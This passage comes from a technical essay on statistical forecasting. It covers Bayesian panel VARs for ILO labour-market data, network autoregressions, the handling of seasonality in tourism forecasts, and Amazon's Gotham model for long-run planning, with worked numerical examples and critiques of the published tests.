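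Point forecasts don't need posterior draws. Strictly, a forecast several months ahead should average over the uncertainty in the coefficients, because it multiplies them together. But when Carriero and colleagues compared this with using the posterior means, the relative errors differed only in the third decimal place. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* also includes the conjugate prior for its speed, because its test re-estimates the models many times.

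For a retailer forecasting 5,000 products with 12 lags, each equation has 60,001 coefficients and the system has 300 million. Inverting the conjugate prior's matrix takes about 44,000 times as much computation as for 131 series. Shortcuts exist for when coefficients far outnumber months, and *Sparse Bayesian vector autoregressions in huge dimensions* (2017) describes one that works well, so with enough effort a forecaster could probably compute the point forecasts. But they would still have to estimate the 12.5 million separate entries of the error covariance matrix from perhaps 120 months of data.

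Even with unlimited computing power, the extra links would improve the forecasts very little. If λ falls only with the square root of the number of series, it would be about 0.006 for 5,000 products. By the earlier formula, the estimates would still keep about 91 per cent of the common movement but only 0.2 per cent of any other movement. A few principal components would give nearly the same forecasts without the 300 million coefficients.

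## Forecasts for many countries: partial pooling across similar systems

A large Bayesian VAR treats every series as a different variable, though the series often measure the same few things in many places. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, has yearly figures on unemployment, employment and labour force participation in 189 countries. Adding output (GDP) gives 756 series, each with 34 values from 1991 to 2024. A single VAR with one lag would have 757 coefficients per equation and 572,292 in all.

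Separate VARs for each country need only five coefficients per equation, or eight with dummy variables for the crisis years 2008, 2020 and 2021. Estimation error would still raise squared forecast errors by about a third, according to the rough calculation used for the appliances. It also seems wasteful to estimate how unemployment responds to output separately for 189 countries without comparing the estimates.

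A Bayesian panel VAR gives each country its own VAR but pulls the coefficients towards values estimated from all the countries. Sanchez-Martinez and Woźniak, in *bpvars vignette*, describe an R package that they designed for the ILO's three labour-market rates. Woźniak (2026), in *Forecasting with Bayesian Panel Vector Autoregressions*, published a version of it in June. (The ILO holds copyright in the package but disclaims responsibility for its results.)

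### The hierarchy

For country $c$, let $y_{c,t}$ hold this year's four values and $x_{c,t}$ last year's values, a constant and any dummies. The model has three levels:

$$y_{c,t} = A_c'\,x_{c,t} + \varepsilon_{c,t}, \qquad \varepsilon_{c,t}\sim N(0,\Sigma_c),$$
$$\text{vec}(A_c)\mid\Sigma_c \sim N\big(\text{vec}(A),\ \Sigma_c\otimes V\big),$$
$$\text{vec}(A) \sim N\big(m\,\text{vec}(M),\ sS\otimes V\big).$$

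Each country's coefficients $A_c$ vary around a global matrix $A$, which has a Minnesota prior. When $m = 1$, the prior is centred on the random walk, $M$, but the program also estimates $m$, so the typical country can be less persistent than a random walk.

Given the country matrices, the estimate of $A$ is a weighted average of them, with more weight on countries with smaller errors. The random walk enters this average as if it were one more country with error covariance $sS$. Because there are 189 real countries, the random walk normally has little influence unless the program estimates $s$ to be very small. Litterman's prior, by contrast, pulled every equation directly towards a random walk.

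The matrix $V$ controls the strength of pooling, and the program estimates it from how far the countries' coefficients scatter around the global ones. When the countries resemble one another, $V$ is small and each country's estimates move most of the way to the global values. They move much less when the countries differ a lot, because $V$ is then large.

### One coefficient

Suppose a country's own data give a coefficient of 0.5 for last year's unemployment, with a standard error of 0.2. The global value is 0.9, and the true coefficients vary between countries with a standard deviation of 0.1. The weighted average from the discussion of shrinkage gives the country's estimate a weight of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2, so the result is

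$$0.2\times 0.5 + 0.8\times 0.9 = 0.82 .$$

Complete pooling would give 0.9 and no pooling would give 0.5. If unemployment is now two points above its normal rate, and nothing else affects it, the forecast three years ahead is 1.1 points above normal with partial pooling, 1.5 with complete pooling and 0.25 with no pooling.

The table shows typical errors for different true spreads between countries. These are root mean squared errors of the coefficient, assuming the global value and the spread are known.

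| Spread between countries | Partially pooled estimate | Typical error, no pooling | Typical error, complete pooling | Typical error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.089 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.141 |
| 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.179 |

Using the same smoothing parameters for every country is complete pooling, which assumes a spread of zero. When the true spread is 0.1 or less, that assumption barely reduces accuracy. Partial pooling helps most near the break-even point found earlier for seasonal indices, where the spread equals the standard error. It is attractive mainly because a forecaster who doesn't know the spread can use it without losing much accuracy.

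In the program, the allowed spread also depends on the country, because $\Sigma_c$ multiplies $V$. If one country's unemployment rate swings twice as widely as another's but follows the same pattern, their coefficients have the same standard error. But the prior for the volatile country is twice as wide, and in the example its estimate would be 0.70 instead of 0.82. Scaling the prior by $\Sigma_c$ makes the computation easier, but there is no obvious economic reason for it.

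Real coefficients are also harder to interpret one at a time. For Australia, the program's estimate for unemployment on its own lag is −0.31, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.92, which looks implausible for such a persistent series. This is probably because the unemployment, employment and participation rates are nearly redundant, since employment equals participation times the share of the labour force with a job. If two thirds of adults are in the labour force, one more point of unemployment means 0.67 points less employment. Last year's employment has a coefficient of −1.86, so the full effect of one more point of unemployment last year is −0.31 + 0.67 × 1.86 = 0.93.

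### What partial pooling costs

Estimating a common α adds one parameter to a numerical search, but estimating the hierarchy requires simulation. The program draws the countries' coefficients given the global values, then the global values given the countries' coefficients, and repeats. Sanchez-Martinez and Woźniak recommend at least 1,000 rounds for the simulation to settle and 1,000 more to keep. Each round takes little computation because it handles one small matrix per country, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of countries.

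Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Forecasting with panel data*, use a shortcut called empirical Bayes. They estimate every unit separately, measure the spread of the estimates, and apply the weighted average once. But sampling error adds to that spread. In the example, the spread would be about 0.22 instead of 0.1, so the country's own estimate would get a weight of 0.56 and the weighted average would be 0.68. Even if all the countries were identical, the weight would be about one half. The shortcut therefore pools too little when units are similar.

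The full hierarchy separates real differences from sampling error, but it requires more assumptions. It needs priors for the spread and for the global values. In simulations by Pesaran and colleagues, the accuracy of a hierarchical Bayesian method was highly sensitive to such choices. The hierarchy also assumes that the countries scatter around a single centre. If rich and poor countries form two clusters, the global value may describe neither. The package can give each group its own centre, and either the user sets the groups or the program estimates them.

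### Tests of the labour-market model

Sanchez-Martinez and Woźniak fitted the model to the first 20 years, forecast the next year, and repeated this until they had forecasts for 2011 to 2024. They compared it with two versions that pool completely within groups, using the same VAR for all countries in a region or at a similar income level. The log score is the logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the actual outcome. Negative log-score differences and RMSE ratios above 1 favour country-specific coefficients.

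| Variable | Log score difference, regions | Log score difference, income groups | Poland's RMSE ratio, regions | Poland's RMSE ratio, income groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | −0.46 | −0.62 | 0.66 | 1.42 |
| Unemployment rate | −0.99 | −1.07 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Employment rate | −1.54 | −1.86 | 1.67 | 3.11 |
| Participation rate | −1.88 | −2.17 | 3.00 | 4.96 |
| All four together | −4.06 | −4.59 | 1.79 | 3.07 |

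A difference of −4.06 means that the country-specific model gave the outcomes 58 times the density, on a geometric average. Sanchez-Martinez and Woźniak add that it predicts Poland better on every variable, but in their own figures the regional VAR had a 42 per cent lower error for Polish unemployment and a 34 per cent lower error for GDP. The combined ratio does not show this because it averages squared errors in different units, and GDP, measured in logarithms, makes up less than 1 per cent of the total.

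Complete pooling's much worse forecasts are little evidence about common smoothing parameters, because the grouped VARs share their constants and error covariances as well as their lag coefficients. Countries in one region must then have the same long-run participation rate and equally large shocks, whereas smoothing with a common α lets each series keep its own level. The test data also include values that ILO statisticians had imputed. Without the imputations, 34 per cent of the observations in the dataset are missing, so the scores partly measure how well one model predicts the output of another.

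The biggest omission is a comparison with separate VARs for each country, which the package can also estimate. Without it, the test shows that partial pooling forecast better than complete pooling, but not that it forecast better than no pooling.

Pesaran and colleagues do make that comparison, though with single regressions instead of VARs. They forecast house prices in 362 US metropolitan areas one quarter ahead and 187 categories of US consumer prices one month ahead. Each estimate uses the latest 60 observations. Squared errors are relative to those from estimating each series separately, and "worst" is the share of series for which a method was the least accurate of the eight they tried.

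| Method | House prices: squared error | Beats separate | Worst | Consumer prices: squared error | Beats separate | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1.00 | – | 57% | 1.00 | – | 44% |
| Complete pooling | 0.92 | 61% | 16% | 0.88 | 44% | 40% |
| Common slopes, own constants | 0.94 | 59% | 25% | 0.88 | 51% | 17% |
| Partial pooling (empirical Bayes) | 0.90 | 94% | 0.3% | 0.89 | 98% | 0% |

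For consumer prices, complete pooling had a slightly lower average error than partial pooling, but it was less accurate than separate estimation in most categories. This is possible because a few very volatile categories can dominate an average of unscaled squared errors. Partial pooling modestly improved the forecasts for nearly every series, which is more useful to anyone who must publish all 187 of them.

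The length of the history matters as much as the similarity of the units. In simulations with predictors one standard deviation from their mean, partial pooling reduced squared errors by 12 to 20 per cent with 20 observations, but by 2 per cent or less with 100. When the units differed most, complete pooling produced squared errors at least 57 per cent higher than separate estimation at 100 observations. The ILO has 34 years of data, which is closer to 20 observations than to 100, so its forecasts probably benefit from partial pooling.

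### Links between countries

Once the program has estimated the coefficients, each country's forecast depends only on that country's past. The model leaves out lagged effects and correlated errors between countries, which *Approximate Bayesian inference and forecasting in huge-dimensional multi-country VARs* (2021) calls dynamic and static interdependencies. If a German recession reduces Polish employment a year later, the model lowers its Polish forecast only after the Polish figures weaken.

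Leaving out common shocks harms worldwide totals most, as it does total appliance sales. If every pair of countries has an error correlation of 0.3, the typical error of a 189-country average is over seven times what it would be if the errors were independent. Dummies for 2008, 2020 and 2021 keep those years from distorting the coefficients. But their future values are zero, so the forecasts for 2025 to 2027 assume no new worldwide crisis of that kind.

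As a partial remedy, the package lets a user fix the future path of GDP, for instance at the International Monetary Fund's projections, and forecast the labour market given that path. If the IMF's economists expect a German recession to slow Poland, that effect enters the forecast through their GDP projection rather than through the model. In the published example, Polish output grows by about 3 per cent a year.

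Other multi-country models include the links between countries directly. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting in a Multi-country Context*, Bai, Carriero and colleagues (2022) found that such models generally forecast output growth, inflation and interest rates in the G7 economies more accurately than single-country models. For euro-area inflation one quarter ahead, *A multi-country dynamic factor model with stochastic volatility for euro area business cycle analysis* (2020) reports that single-country models gave better density forecasts only for the Netherlands, Austria and Finland. With 189 countries, however, a forecaster has to restrict which countries can affect which others.

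### Effects only from neighbours

A network autoregression does this by letting each series respond only to its own past and to averages over its neighbours. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Bayesian Generalized Network Autoregressive Model with Structured Shrinkage and Persistence Priors*, combine it with partial pooling. For series $i$,

$$y_{i,t} = \mu_i + \sum_{j=1}^{p}\Big[\alpha_{i,j}\,y_{i,t-j} + \sum_{r}\beta_{j,r}\,\bar y^{(r)}_{i,t-j}\Big] + \varepsilon_{i,t},$$

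where $\bar y^{(r)}_{i,t-j}$ is the average, $j$ periods ago, of the series $r$ steps away in the network. (Here α is a lag coefficient, not a smoothing parameter.) The own-lag coefficients vary around a common value for each lag, so they are partially pooled. The neighbour effects β are the same for every series, so they are completely pooled. Their prior variance is proportional to $j^{-a}r^{-d}$, which shrinks distant lags and distant neighbours more strongly, and the program estimates both rates of decay.

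Kim and Kim tested the model on wind speeds at 50 connected weather stations in England and Wales. With five lags and neighbours up to three steps away, the model has 315 coefficients, compared with 12,550 for a VAR. They estimated it on 240 observations and forecast the next five, repeating this from 15 starting points.

| Model | RMSE | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
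| Network model with priors | 0.477 | 92.6% | 1.65 |
| Network model without priors | 0.490 | – | – |
| Standard Bayesian VAR | 0.541 | 87.2% | 1.43 |

The full model's error was 12 per cent below the Bayesian VAR's. Most of that reduction came from the network restriction, because the version without priors, with lags and neighbours selected by BIC, already had an error 9 per cent below the VAR's.

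The Bayesian VAR may have been a weak benchmark. In simulations with 20 series and 20 observations, the true noise had a standard deviation of 0.32, but the VAR's typical error on the fitted data was only 0.08. Such a close fit suggests its prior was far too loose for a system of that size. Even with 160 observations, its 95 per cent intervals covered only about 74 per cent of outcomes. Kim and Kim also generated all the simulated data from network models, which favours their method.

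Location suggests an obvious network for wind stations, but for countries a forecaster would have to choose between shared borders, trade and finance, and the wrong network could hide important links. The model also assumes that errors are uncorrelated across series, so it passes shocks to neighbours with a delay but makes no allowance for shocks that hit all series in the same period.

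## Tourist arrivals: how each method handles seasonality

Monthly and quarterly tourist arrivals have a strong seasonal pattern, unlike the annual labour-market figures for 189 countries used in the panel VAR. The pattern differs between source countries because school holidays and festivals fall at different times, and it can shift when airlines add routes or tastes change. Vector exponential smoothing has a seasonal component, but a VAR doesn't, so the forecaster has to add seasonal terms to the model or remove the seasonal pattern from the data first.

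### The vector seasonal component

Athanasopoulos and de Silva (2012), in *Multivariate exponential smoothing for forecasting tourist arrivals*, added seasonal indices to the vector models with a local level, local trend or damped trend. If month $t$ falls in calendar month $j$, the forecast for all the source countries together is

$$\hat y_t = \ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1} + s_{j,t-1},$$

where $s_{j,t-1}$ holds one index per country. The package guide by tsmodels, which builds on their model, gives an update that keeps the indices adding up to zero. For monthly data it is

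$$s_{j,t} = s_{j,t-1} + \tfrac{11}{12}\,K e_t, \qquad s_{k,t} = s_{k,t-1} - \tfrac{1}{12}\,K e_t \quad \text{for } k \neq j .$$

The matrix $K$ is the persistence matrix for the seasonal indices. The rise of 11/12 in one month cancels the eleven falls of 1/12 in the others.

Suppose 10,000 more British visitors arrive in January than forecast. If Britain's diagonal entry in $K$ is 0.24, the correction is 2,400. The British January index rises by 2,200 and each of the other eleven falls by 200. If $K$ also has an entry of 0.06 for the effect of British errors on Irish indices, the Irish January index rises by 550 and each of the other Irish indices falls by 50.

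Without the normalisation, the average of the twelve British indices would drift up by 200. As with a single series, this need not harm the forecasts, but the forecaster could no longer read the level as seasonally adjusted arrivals.

The idea of correcting one country's seasonal estimates with another's errors dates back to at least 1989, when *Multivariate exponential smoothing* described a procedure that smooths each series separately and then adjusts its level, trend and seasonal effects using information from the other series.

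Athanasopoulos and de Silva tested their models on arrivals from 11 source countries to Australia and New Zealand. The vector models generally forecast more accurately than single-series alternatives, a better result than de Silva got with Australian economic data. Their models used a diagonal error covariance matrix, so correlated errors cannot explain the improvement over single-series models. It must have come from shared parameters or from effects between countries, but the overall comparison does not separate the two.

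### Bayesian VARs for Hong Kong and Thailand

Wong, Song and Chon (2006), in *Bayesian Models for Tourism Demand Forecasting*, knew of no earlier Bayesian VAR for tourism. They avoided seasonality by using annual data. They fitted a separate VAR to each of six long-haul markets for Hong Kong, using four series: arrivals, income in the source country, the relative cost of living in Hong Kong, and prices in competing Asian destinations. With two lags, each equation had nine coefficients, plus dummies for events such as the oil crisis, to estimate from 22 usable years of data. By the rough calculation used for the appliances, estimation error alone would raise the squared error of an unrestricted VAR by about three quarters.

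The table shows RMSEs relative to a no-change forecast, averaged over one, two and three years ahead. Both Bayesian models have λ = 0.1. In the model with θ = 0.01, the effects of other series are negligible, so it is in practice a single-series autoregression with shrinkage.

| Source country | Autoregression, almost no prior | VAR, almost no prior | Bayesian, θ = 0.01 | Bayesian, θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
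| Australia | 1.01 | 2.28 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Canada | 0.77 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 1.07 |
| France | 0.96 | 3.99 | 1.21 | 1.74 |
| Germany | 1.38 | 1.49 | 1.36 | 1.40 |
| UK | 0.98 | 2.27 | 0.89 | 1.08 |
| US | 0.83 | 2.22 | 0.78 | 1.08 |

The prior greatly improved the VAR in most countries, as it had for Litterman. (Wong and colleagues write that the Bayesian VARs "invariably" outperformed the unrestricted ones, but for Canada the version with θ = 0.5 had a larger mean absolute error.)

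The models in the two right-hand columns apply the same shrinkage to a series' own lags, one with the other series and one without. Litterman's tests did not include this comparison. In all six countries, including the other series made the forecasts worse, and less accurate than a no-change forecast. Even when Wong and colleagues chose the values of θ to minimise the errors in the hold-out period, the forecasts were no better on average than with θ = 0.5. Their explanation is that income and prices affect travel within the same year, so last year's values come too late to help.

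The test is tiny, because estimation runs to 1996 and the data end in 2000, leaving each country with four forecasts one year ahead and two forecasts three years ahead. The first test year was also the year of the Asian financial crisis. But the result fits a wider pattern. *The tourism forecasting competition* found pure time-series methods more accurate for tourism than models with explanatory variables, and naive forecasts hard to beat on annual data.

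Cao (2022), in *Vector Autoregressive Models*, removed seasonality from quarterly data before fitting any models. Cao forecast Thailand's tourism exports, meaning what foreign visitors spend there, using the country's GDP and consumer prices as the other two series. Each model used a rolling 15-year window to forecast the quarters from 2017 to 2019. Cao also tried global VARs, which add trade-weighted averages of the same variables in 23 other countries. The figures are MAPEs in per cent.

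| Model | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.2 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 10.9 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.2 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| VAR | 3.0 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| Bayesian VAR | 2.0 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Global VAR | 2.9 | 5.7 | 9.8 | 22.4 |
| Bayesian global VAR | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 11.3 |

The Bayesian VAR was 3 to 7 per cent more accurate than exponential smoothing at every horizon, and about a third more accurate than the unrestricted VAR. Some of the gap between the two VARs may not be due to the prior. In Cao's code, the unrestricted VAR includes a time trend and three seasonal dummies, although the data were already seasonally adjusted, while the Bayesian VAR includes neither. The code also uses the actual future values of the foreign averages in the unrestricted global VAR, which no forecaster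 would have had, but that model was still the least accurate at horizons of two quarters or more.

With only 12 forecasts per horizon for one country, the differences among the better models could easily be due to chance. The Bayesian global VAR has some support from *Modeling and forecasting regional tourism demand* (Assaf, Li and colleagues, 2019), which found it consistently more accurate than three other kinds of VAR for nine countries in Southeast Asia, one to four quarters ahead. Other VARs are easier to beat than separate smoothing models, though. For monthly arrivals in Vienna, Gunter and Önder (2016), in *Forecasting city arrivals with Google Analytics*, used Bayesian estimation to fit VARs with ten measures of traffic to the city's tourism website. A single-series benchmark was most accurate at one and two months ahead, and combinations of forecasts were most accurate from three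 months on.

### The Minnesota prior and lag 12

The Minnesota prior suits annual or seasonally adjusted data but works badly on monthly data with a raw seasonal pattern. With λ = 0.2, the prior standard deviation on a series' own twelfth lag is 0.2/12 = 0.017. Forecasting each month with the value from the same month last year requires a coefficient of one on that lag, which is 60 standard deviations from the prior mean of zero.

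The data can't easily overcome a prior that tightens at longer lags. Suppose a series has a fixed seasonal pattern whose standard deviation is twice that of the monthly noise. If the twelfth lag is the only predictor, its best coefficient is 0.8, but with ten years of data the prior shrinks it to about 0.10. If the prior standard deviation were 0.2 at every lag instead of falling at longer lags, the coefficient would be about 0.77.

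Shorter lags can partly take over. A pattern that rises and falls smoothly once a year satisfies

$$s_t = 1.73\,s_{t-1} - s_{t-2}$$

exactly, so two lags are enough to continue it. But those coefficients are 3.7 and 10 prior standard deviations from their means, and a pattern with a sharp peak at Christmas or Lunar New Year needs many more lags. If the prior wins, the forecast made in January for July is close to January's value and misses the whole seasonal swing. Economists seldom run into this because statistical offices publish most of the series they use in adjusted form.

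### Putting the season into a VAR

The simplest way to model seasonality in a Bayesian VAR is to add eleven seasonal dummies to each equation, with flat priors so that their coefficients are not shrunk. In an equation centred on a random walk, the December dummy measures the typical change from November to December. The seasonal pattern is then the same every year.

Seasonal dummies also keep a VAR from mistaking shared seasonality for a predictive link between series. If British and German arrivals in Australia both peak in December, their raw figures move closely together even if neither helps to predict the other, and a VAR without dummies may use German arrivals as a proxy for the time of year. *Univariate versus multivariate time series forecasting* (2003) therefore examines whether arrivals from different countries are still significantly correlated after allowing for each series' own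 past.

A forecaster who expects the pattern to change can model the difference from the same month last year. With the usual prior mean of one on the first lag of these differences, the forecast is centred on

$$y_t = y_{t-12} + (y_{t-1} - y_{t-13}).$$

If 130,000 tourists came last December, and arrivals this November were 90,000, up from 85,000 a year earlier, the forecast adds that increase of 5,000 to last December's figure and gives 135,000 for this December. With a prior mean of zero, the forecast would be 130,000, the same as last December.

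Differencing imposes last year's pattern completely. The alternative is to keep the data in levels and change the prior means, either to one on lag 12 and zero elsewhere, or to one on lags 1 and 12, minus one on lag 13 and zero elsewhere. The estimates can then depart from last year's pattern where the data support it, but this also requires a looser prior on the seasonal lags. With the standard deviation still at 0.017, the coefficient of 0.8 in the example would be 12 standard deviations from its new prior mean of one. A sum-of-coefficients prior needs no change, because the coefficients on a series' own lags add up to one in all these cases. Canova, and separately Raynauld and Simonato, developed seasonal priors for Bayesian VARs in the early 1990s.

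With α = 0, γ = 1 and no trend, the additive seasonal method of exponential smoothing resembles a model centred on last year's value, because its forecast repeats the figure from a year ago.

### Fixed or evolving patterns

The choice between seasonal dummies and last year's value depends on how fast the seasonal pattern changes. Suppose the level is known, the monthly noise has variance one, and each seasonal index changes by a random step each year. After ten years of data, the expected squared errors of a forecast for the next year are as follows.

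| Variance of the yearly step | Dummies (ten-year average) | Last year's value | Smoothing with the best γ | Best γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.49 | 2.10 | 1.37 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 3.03 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

Seasonal dummies forecast well when the seasonal pattern is stable and badly when it changes quickly. Last year's value is a poor forecast for a stable pattern because it repeats last year's noise. Smoothing can handle both stable and fast-changing patterns, and those in between, with one parameter, γ, but γ has to be estimated, whereas the table takes it as given. A Bayesian VAR with a seasonal prior can reduce the weight on last December, but with 13 lags it cannot average over earlier Decembers as smoothing does, because it would need 24 lags to include a second one.

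Real series differ in how stable their seasonal patterns are. In tsmodels' example with newsagents' turnover in eight Australian regions, the estimated seasonal smoothing parameter γ is practically zero in six regions, 0.15 in Victoria and 0.29 in the remaining one. Seasonal dummies could therefore have described the pattern in six of the regions over more than 30 years of data.

Seasonal patterns in tourism may be less stable. *Effect of seasonality treatment on the forecasting performance of tourism demand models* (Shen, Li and Song, 2009) tested quarterly British leisure travel to seven countries for seasonal unit roots. In a series with such a root, shocks permanently change the seasonal pattern. Each of the seven arrivals series had at least one seasonal root that the tests could not rule out. For France, Italy, Spain and Canada, the tests could not rule out any of the seasonal roots,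 which calls for differencing against the same quarter of the previous year. British income showed no sign of a seasonal root. However, the test assumes the roots exist unless the data show otherwise, and with 84 quarters of data it can easily miss a fixed pattern. The results are therefore weaker evidence of changing seasonality than they may seem.

Shen and colleagues then forecast 1997 to 2004 with nine models. They gave the VAR seasonal dummies and used seasonal differences in the error correction models, which model changes in the series and pull it back towards a long-run relation. The error correction model estimated by Johansen's method was the most accurate overall, and the single-series models also did well, though no method was best in every situation. Shen and colleagues conclude that the treatment of seasonality affects accuracy and that testing for seasonal roots first can improve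 it. They may be right, but the models with seasonal dummies also differed in other ways from those with seasonal differences. Trying each treatment in the same VAR would be a cleaner test.

### Amounts, percentages and short histories

The seasonal component in Athanasopoulos and de Silva's model is additive, so it can lag when seasonal swings grow with the market. Suppose January arrivals are always 1.4 times the level, while the level grows steadily from 100,000 to 200,000 over ten years. The January index should rise from 40,000 to 80,000. With γ = 0.1 it reaches only about 54,000, even if the level is always correct, and the forecast for the tenth January is 9 per cent too low. A larger γ would follow the growth more closely but would also pick up more noise.

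Taking logarithms, as in the Walmart models, solves this in either method. The tsvets package can choose a transformation from the Box–Cox family, which includes both raw figures and logarithms, and the newsagents' model uses a Box–Cox transformation. If the pattern is partly proportional, a transformation between these two may fit best.

When histories are short, each way of handling seasonality in a VAR leaves little data for estimation. Two years of monthly data leave 12 usable months after yearly differencing and 11 for a VAR with 13 lags. Dummies keep more of the data, but each seasonal index is then estimated from only two observations. Vector smoothing can share the seasonal indices, or only their starting values, across a group of similar series. A Bayesian VAR could do something similar by pulling each source country's dummy coefficients towards a common average. The ILO's panel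 VAR would do this automatically if the user entered seasonal dummies, because it partially pools the coefficients on dummies along with its other coefficients.

### Forecasting adjusted data when the actual figures matter

Seasonal adjustment avoids most of these difficulties and is a sensible choice for forecasting the trend in tourism. But a hotel or an airport has to plan for actual arrivals in August, so it has to multiply the adjusted forecast by a forecast of the August seasonal index, which adds its own error. If the adjusted forecast has a typical error of 4 per cent and the index has an independent error of 3 per cent, the forecast of actual arrivals has an error of 5 per cent, and an interval based on the adjusted model alone would be a fifth too narrow.

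Cao's one-quarter-ahead error of 2.0 per cent therefore applies to seasonally adjusted visitor spending, and the unadjusted figures would probably have been harder to forecast. The test may also understate the errors of all the models. Standard adjustment methods estimate each quarter's seasonal index partly from later years, and Cao apparently adjusted the whole series before dividing it into estimation and test periods. The figures used for estimation would then contain some information from the test period. To reproduce what a forecaster could have known, the adjustment has to be rerun at each starting date, using only the data up to that point.

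Adjusting each series separately also discards the information each series contains about the others' seasonal patterns. If a holiday moves travel from July to August in ten source countries at once, a joint model can detect the change sooner than ten separate adjustments can. A VAR fitted to the adjusted figures can no longer detect that shift.

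## Planning forecasts at a large online retailer: trends and long-run assumptions

A company that builds warehouses has to judge how fast demand will grow over several years, and it has much less evidence for this than for seasonal patterns, which repeat every year and can be checked often. Guha, Jang and Tambalotti (2025), in *Challenges in Achieving Explainability & Control with Supply Chain Forecasts*, describe how Amazon makes this judgment with Gotham, a Bayesian state space model in production since 2020. All three work at Amazon, so this is the company's own account, and it gives no accuracy figures for Amazon's demand.

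Gotham forecasts totals, such as revenue from electronics or the number of packages shipped. Planners use them to decide how much capacity to build, how much stock to buy and how many people to hire. These decisions cost billions of dollars. Guha and colleagues name three needs besides accuracy. The forecasts have to agree with one another, because the finance team plans from revenue and the transport team from packages. If the forecasts disagree, the company could pay for capacity it cannot staff. People also have to be able to see and change a forecast's long-run assumptions. Finally, the model has to take in other teams' plans, such as faster delivery, but still work when no plan exists. Guha's team tried deep learning models and found them accurate but too hard to explain and control.

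### Trend, cycle and one-off shocks

The core model uses monthly data in logarithms and splits each series' growth since the same month last year into three parts:

$$y_{i,t}-y_{i,t-12} = \sum_k \lambda_{ik} f_{k,t} + g_{i,t} + (u_{i,t}-u_{i,t-12}), \qquad f_{k,t}=f_{k,t-1}+\eta_{k,t} .$$

The sum over $k$ is the trend. Each factor $f_k$ is a growth rate that several series share, such as growth in demand for clothing, and follows a random walk. The team usually sets the loadings $\lambda_{ik}$ by hand to 1, 0 or −1. The cycle $g$ holds temporary departures from the trend and follows a VAR. The last part covers changes in seasonality and one-off events, such as an internet outage or the extra day in a leap year.

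A standard Bayesian VAR uses one set of coefficients to describe both the long run and the short run, whereas Gotham uses its VAR only for the cycle. Gotham's trend is closer to exponential smoothing with a common slope, but its growth has separate permanent and temporary shocks. The model must therefore estimate how much of each unexpected change will last. Guha and colleagues do not describe the prior on the VAR coefficients, so the amount of shrinkage is unclear.

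Because the number of VAR coefficients grows with the square of the number of series, the team models only the top-level series jointly. For a breakdown, such as electronics by country of manufacture, it models the logarithm of each country's share of the total in the same way. A change in the electronics forecast then carries over to every country, but a change in a country's forecast does not affect the total. The forecast shares may not add up to 100 per cent. If two countries have 60 and 40 per cent of sales, and the first's log share rises by 0.05 a year while the second's falls by 0.05, the shares add up to 108 per cent after five years. The system presumably rescales them, though the paper does not explain how.

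Planners can change the trend by adding a synthetic observation, much as invented months of data impose a prior on a large VAR. Suppose electronics normally grows by 10 per cent a year and growth jumps to 50 per cent. The model treats most of the jump as temporary and might estimate trend growth at 15 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.06 in logarithms. If planners know that a lasting policy change caused the jump, they can enter a trend of 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.03. The weighted average of the two trends, taken in logarithms, is 42 per cent. If the planners had entered a standard deviation of 0.06, it would be 31 per cent.

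The adjustment also spreads to other series through the shared factors. If a general retail factor accounts for a fifth of the uncertainty about the electronics trend, a fifth of the adjustment goes to that factor, and trend growth in clothing rises by more than four points. The rise in clothing makes sense if the policy helps all products, but not if it helps only electronics.

A second synthetic observation can bring growth back to 10 per cent in five years' time, as Guha and colleagues suggest for a policy that should boost growth for only a year or two. But the expected path of a random walk between two fixed points is a straight line, so trend growth would still be 32 per cent after two years. Sales after five years would be 3.0 times today's, compared with 1.9 times if growth came back to 10 per cent within two years. The planners therefore need another synthetic observation at month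 24.

### How far a trend should run

The long-run assumptions in other methods are harder to see. Suppose a product now sells 200 units a month. Sales have recently risen by 2 units a month, but the average rise over the past ten years was 0.5 units a month. The table shows how much each assumption adds to the latest level.

| Assumption | 1 month | 12 months | 24 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
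| Smoothing, level only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothing, undamped slope | +2.0 | +24 | +48 | +120 |
| Smoothing, φ = 0.98 | +2.0 | +21.1 | +37.7 | +68.8 |
| Smoothing, φ = 0.9 | +1.8 | +12.9 | +16.6 | +18.0 |
| Lasting slope of 1.2, fading slope of 0.8 | +1.9 | +19.6 | +35.4 | +79.2 |
| Random walk with average drift | +0.5 | +6 | +12 | +30 |
| Stationary VAR with a mean of 180 | −1.0 | −9.2 | −14.2 | −19.1 |

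Smoothing extrapolates the latest slope, whereas a VAR close to a random walk extrapolates the average change per period over the whole estimation sample. The row with two slopes resembles Gotham, which keeps the permanent part of growth while the rest fades.

The forecasts for next month all lie between 199 and 202 units, but those for five years ahead range from 181 to 320. Most estimation methods use one-month errors, which provide little evidence about the long-run assumption. Raising the damping parameter φ from 0.9 to 0.98 adds less than 0.2 units to next month's forecast but 51 units to the forecast for five years ahead. A damped trend is a good default for stock control, but with φ = 0.9 it forecasts almost no growth after the second year, which is a strong assumption for a growing retailer.

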